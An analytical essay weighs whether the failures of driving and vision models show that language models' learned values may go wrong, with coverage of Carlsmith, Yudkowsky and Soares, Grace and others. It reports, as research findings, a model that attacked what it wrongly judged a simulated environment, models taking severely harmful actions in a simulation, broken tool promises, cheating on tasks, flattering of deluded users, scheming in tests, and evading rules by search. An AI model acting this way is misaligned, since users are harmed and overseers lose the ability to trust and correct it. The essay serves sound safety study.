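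An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did if Anthropic began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. The model's belief about the environment strongly affected whether it stopped, but it was slow to form the right belief. It also had no approved way to give up. When the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

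Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which counts against the idea that the tasks directly rewarded it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took that action only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show whether they would have stopped if the systems had been real.

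## Whether the lesson carries over from driving to values

The failures of driving and vision models are evidence about the values of language models only if the two kinds of model are alike in the right ways. Written out, the argument from one to the other has five premises:

1. Driving and vision models agree with people about familiar cases but depart from them in new ones, because they have learned different categories.
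2. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm in much the same way.
3. Developers will not find and correct the differences in time.
4. A model with skewed concepts will make skewed choices.
5. In the situations that matter most, those choices will do serious harm.

If all five premises are true, nobody should trust a language model's values outside familiar situations. The experiments and crash records bear mostly on the first premise. The others depend on how closely a language model resembles a self-driving car in how it is trained, how people can check it and how it uses its concepts.

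### Shared method

Cummings makes the most direct case for the second premise, arguing in IEEE Spectrum that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots rest on the same principles. Both use statistics to predict the next word or steering input, and give heavy weight to the most recent words or actions. Both can also react to changes that a person would ignore. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and a chatbot may reply differently if someone reorders the words of a prompt.

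Language models do resemble copycat planners, which learn by imitation and fail because they rely too much on recent actions. Language models also begin with imitation learning, when they learn to predict human text. But networks that share a method can still learn different things. CLIP and ResNet-101 both guess from statistics, yet CLIP recognised far more of the photographs that had misled older networks. It is also no longer fair to say of the leading models, as Cummings did of language models in 2023, that they have no real knowledge and cannot judge whether their estimates are good enough.

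Adversarial images also support the second premise, because they suggest that a classifier can label ordinary pictures of cats correctly while using features that people don't use. Good answers on ordinary cases are therefore less reassuring from a network than from a person. Someone who passes a bar exam probably has many legal skills that the exam didn't test, because those skills tend to go together in people. We don't have enough experience with AI systems to know which of their skills go together.

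This inference has a gap, because the fault may lie in how a network processes pixels, not in its concept of a cat, and a language model doesn't learn about honesty from pixels. The nearest equivalent in text is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model ignore its rules. Skilled users often find jailbreaks within hours of a model's release, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a jailbroken model may still recognise that a request is harmful, since models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

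### What human text supplies

A network that learns to steer from recordings never learns why the driver stopped, whereas a language model is trained on a vast amount of text about promises, lies and good excuses before anyone trains it to be an assistant. In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this difference to argue that models have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection could not shape human motives around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because until recently nobody had that concept.

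Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He thinks anyone who treats strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also take into account the many cases where models behave well. When models misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or playing a role. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern, since the models in those experiments became bad in ways that people have words for. He concedes that the evidence from inside models is selective, because researchers tend to report the parts they can understand.

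*Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, an informal account of watching language models, describes a similar impression. Its author had expected to find things like emotions with no human counterpart, but noticed almost none. But a model trained to write like a person would give this impression whatever was going on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about friendliness, arguing that acting friendly doesn't make a model friendly, just as playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn it into one. They expect models to have strange drives that mostly lead to helpful behavior, and they list cases where the behavior wasn't helpful.

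Most of their cases concern motives, such as cheating on programming tasks, but two, both involving models that are now old, look more like differences in concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the video game Minecraft, repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them from threats. This is an anecdote from social media, and the model may have had a sound idea of protection but a poor plan. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other language models judged delightful. This case is more interesting because it resembles the finding that image networks' outputs match one another more than they match people's. Language models may share a category of good writing that differs from ours, even though they were trained on so much of what people admire.

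Driving provides a partial test of Carlsmith's argument, because some driving models start out as language models. Song and colleagues trained one that could name the right manoeuvre for a scene, but learning to drive had not taught it to use that knowledge when planning. The second premise is therefore stronger as a claim about which concepts later training connects to a language model's choices than as a claim about which concepts the model has.

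### Whether anyone can check

If a car's software misses a pedestrian, a second sensor, a person looking at the recording or the next few seconds of driving can usually reveal the mistake. Engineers can then add the case to the training data. This gives us reason to doubt that driving software will learn a deeply alien model of the physical world, and to expect that developers could correct it if it did. For many questions about values, however, the only available check is what people say when asked.

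Checking a model's answers against human judgments can teach it the wrong thing. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20 of them. A model that always gives the true answer agrees with the raters 980 times. A model that predicts what the raters will say can agree with them all 1,000 times, so training on their judgments favours the second model. The spurious cue in the braking example had the same kind of advantage. The two models differ only where someone could fool the raters. More raters would not help if they all made the same mistakes, whereas in driving a laser scan can correct a person who overlooked a pedestrian in the dark.

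However, some questions about values have checkable answers. Researchers could see whether o3 had broken its promise not to use a tool, and a program can check whether a model lied about passing a test. And some driving decisions have no clear right answer. No sensor can measure how much a considerate driver should slow down beside a parked bus with children around it, and the driver in the recording may have been careless.

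Even classifying simple objects can require a decision about what counts. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has seen only forks with three to five tines. It may well misclassify a fork with two or six, but people might also wonder whether these are really forks. The remedy is to decide carefully how the system should classify such edge cases, then add them to the training data. For honesty, someone would have to decide whether a tactful evasion counts as a lie, and people would disagree.

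Tests of language models have a further weakness. A capable language model might do well on its tests in order to mislead its developers about what it will do later, which, as Carlsmith notes, nobody worries about with an image classifier. Even perfectly accurate grading of such a model's answers would leave its later behaviour uncertain. Developers are therefore more likely to miss a skewed concept in a language model than in a car, particularly where raters judge by impression. But finding out how often they will miss one requires studying language models rather than cars.

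### Knowing and caring

A model may understand what people want and still do something else. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions. The models readily say that this is harmful and wrong when asked about it in the abstract. They consider whether a model loses access to this knowledge six hours into a conversation with a disturbed person, or whether it is pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. Asking the model during such a conversation whether its replies were doing harm would help distinguish these explanations.

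Like VAD and the later o3 checkpoints, these chatbots suggest that a model can make bad choices without having bad concepts. This undermines the argument from alien concepts, but it gives little reason to trust a model's values.

Skewed concepts can still be enough to produce the wrong values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen when a machine infers people's values from their actions. In its example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

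The usual method for such inferences is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible. It relies on a transition function, T, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Rane and colleagues add the person's *construal*, T̃, a simplified version of T that the person actually plans with. The standard method estimates the rewards R from the observed path alone, and theirs estimates the rewards and the construal together:

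standard: P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)

with construals: P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on how far apart the two methods' results can be, measured by the total reward that a learner using each method would earn on the real task:

gap ≤ D × R_max × γ / (1 − γ)²

Here D is the largest difference between T and T̃ for any action, R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1, and the person is wrong about 5% of the probability for some action, then D is 0.1 and the gap can be as large as 9. The largest possible total reward is 10, so a small misunderstanding could lose nearly all of it. This is an upper limit, and it does not show that small misunderstandings usually lose so much.

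Rane and colleagues then simulated people walking through three small mazes to one of two goals. Some blocks in the mazes had passable squares, which they call notches, that some of the simulated walkers did not notice. In the hardest case, a walker who ignored the notches could reach the preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred the other goal, while the method with construals inferred the preference correctly.

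So did 70% of the 100 people who watched the same paths, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. However, the instructions had told them that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use such information, but not that they would have thought of it unprompted. People's average judgments also correlated better with the new method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but these correlations are based on only four cases.

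The machine in these experiments had a more accurate map than the person, not an alien concept, and it erred by treating the person as if they had the same map. The same error is possible when a model learns from ratings. If a rater approves a program without noticing a bug, a reward model that ignores what raters overlook may wrongly learn that the rater prefers programs with bugs. A language model might avoid this error, since human writing has many examples of people acting on false beliefs. The result supports a limited form of the fourth premise: a mismatch in concepts can produce a large error in the learned values, even if the machine reasons well and the person hides nothing.

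### Sorting cases and searching for extremes

A category that sorts ordinary cases well may fail when an agent searches for the case that fits it best. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would have so many new options that practically all its choices would be extreme by present standards, just as most modern food would have been extreme to our ancestors. The best solution to a problem also tends to lie at an extreme. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an optimiser will often push any variable its objective leaves out to an extreme value. For example, a car told only to minimise travel time would accelerate and brake as hard as it could, even if this made its passengers uncomfortable.

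Zack Davis applies this to learned categories in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). Davis argues that a function that is right about almost every natural input is still unsafe if a system uses it to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. The essay describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it, in a space with many dimensions. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. But its boundary was the wrong shape, and a search could find points on each sphere that it misclassified, even though random testing had almost no chance of finding them.

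Davis then asks whether better training could remove these errors, a question Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed in 2018. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned that more computing power would not remove. Christiano thought a network probably just needed to be larger and train on more data to classify every altered image correctly, and that training on adversarial examples would then work.

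Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the worst small change to each image:

minimise the average of: the largest loss on x + δ, over all changes δ no bigger than ε

Later results give Christiano's view some support. Madry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in this way. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that people would also notice, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks similarly on photographs, then searched for changes that would alter the networks' answers. These changes were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two ImageNet pictures, but they altered people's answers too. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Davis cautiously concludes that it may be feasible to remove the quirks that make networks respond to changes people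 would ignore.

Readers of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that adversarial training would work for values. It needs a limit on what the adversary may do, and there is no obvious limit for a powerful agent trying to change the world. It also needs correct labels. For images, researchers assume that changing a few pixels doesn't change the correct label, but one reader argued that a tiny change to a business plan can determine whether the business succeeds. The images that fooled Gaziv's robust networks also fooled people, so a thorough search might also find cases where human judgment about values is wrong.

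In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether small errors in an AI's values would do so much harm. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part can ruin the rest. An AI that didn't value avoiding boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would ruin a face too, but image generators almost never leave it out. People make that kind of mistake when they draw from memory or write down their values by hand. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and the fragility argument shows little about errors of that kind.

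Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how a period of reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the result might be no worse than leaving the future to another person. The danger then depends on how large the error in the AI's values is, and she knows of no slight error that would clearly be catastrophic. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share our values, because its real values could be anything.

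The obvious reply to Grace is that drawing typical faces is a different task from finding the most face-like image possible. When researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's response, the simplest method tends to produce noise and odd patterns that no person would call a face. Her defenders answer that generators don't work this way, and that the most probable face from one looks normal. Both sides are right about the systems they describe. An AI that imitates typical good conduct resembles the generator, while one that scores possible futures and pursues the highest-scoring one resembles the search for an image that maximizes the classifier's response.

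Carlsmith finds it unclear how best to test this. Today's image models draw sensible pictures when asked for the most cat-like image, but those may not be the images that would score highest on their concept of a cat. Similarly, people may not know which food they would like best. Nobody knows what a search for the image that a human brain would rate most cat-like would find.

Training language models against reward models was a mild search of this kind, and the longer answers it produced were only tedious. Yudkowsky and Soares have far more powerful searches in mind, so the fifth premise depends heavily on what future systems will do with their concepts.

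### Refusing and optimising

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He thinks the aim should be AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI checks whether its own action would involve lying, for example, instead of trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. This is closer to recognising whether a picture shows a cat than to creating the most cat-like picture possible.

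He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be safe too, since its concept only has to agree with honesty in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples, and we could still trust both in an unusual situation. An AI can also use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds. An AI that used schmonesty this way would never look for the most schmonest action. Even if it did, that action need not involve taking over the world, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

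Carlsmith's main complaint about the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI with alien motives would behave strangely in some cases, and conclude from this that it would behave catastrophically in the cases that matter. They anticipate this objection and argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but avoidable, because developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it any.

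His essay also lists several ways in which refusal could fail:

- **Unblocked routes.** An AI with a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of dishonest plans. It would stop 99 out of 100 single attempts, but a planner that could try 500 independent variations would find one that passes 99.3% of the time. Refusing then becomes vulnerable to search as well.
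- **Weight.** The AI may care about honesty, but not enough. If it cares too much, it may become too cautious to be useful.
- **New ways of thinking.** A concept that the AI learned in one picture of the world may no longer apply clearly after it adopts another, as when physicists moved from Newton's mechanics to quantum mechanics.
- **Scheming.** The AI may behave well in tests in order to gain the chance to behave badly later.

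He also grants that alien concepts make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier. Some AI systems will need long-term goals, because customers will want them to make money over years. He is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability than about superintelligence, and calls relying on strange, poorly understood drives "an extremely scary situation".

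A self-driving car can recognise something important and still give it too little weight. Waymo's software apparently recognised stopped school buses but sometimes gave more weight to getting out of the way. Self-driving cars also show that refusing to act is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Cummings explains in IEEE Spectrum that they stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty, and that stopped cars have blocked streets and emergency vehicles. In one case, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. A language model can usually decline a request without doing much harm, but one that runs a power grid or a hospital ward might do serious harm by stopping.

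Carlsmith's distinction weakens the fifth premise for AI that has few dangerous options and no strong long-term goals. It is much less reassuring about AI that plans far ahead and can look for ways around its own rules.

### Which premises the driving evidence reaches

The driving evidence supports the claim that imitation can teach a model the wrong reasons for acting, but that is only part of the first premise. Most of the better evidence about object categories comes from image classifiers.

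Driving supports the second premise only by showing that the same kind of training can produce shortcuts. It cannot show which concepts a model learns from human text. Driving models that use language provide the closest evidence, and they suggest that a model can have a good concept without using it in its decisions. This also counts against a simple reading of the fourth premise, because a model's choices can be wrong even when its concepts are sound, or can follow a spurious cue that its concepts would have ruled out.

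The driving experiments cannot test the third and fifth premises. Engineers can usually find out what was on the road, so the history of driving errors does not show how long a mistaken idea of honesty could survive among raters who share it. The fifth premise is untested because none of the planners in these experiments was looking for a way around a rule. To test it, researchers would have to give a language model a goal and a rule that obstructs it, then increase the number of possible ways to reach the goal. If the model kept to the purpose of the rule however many options it had, Carlsmith's hope would gain support. If it increasingly found options that broke the rule in substance but satisfied the model's own version of it, that would be better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares than any driving experiment can provide.
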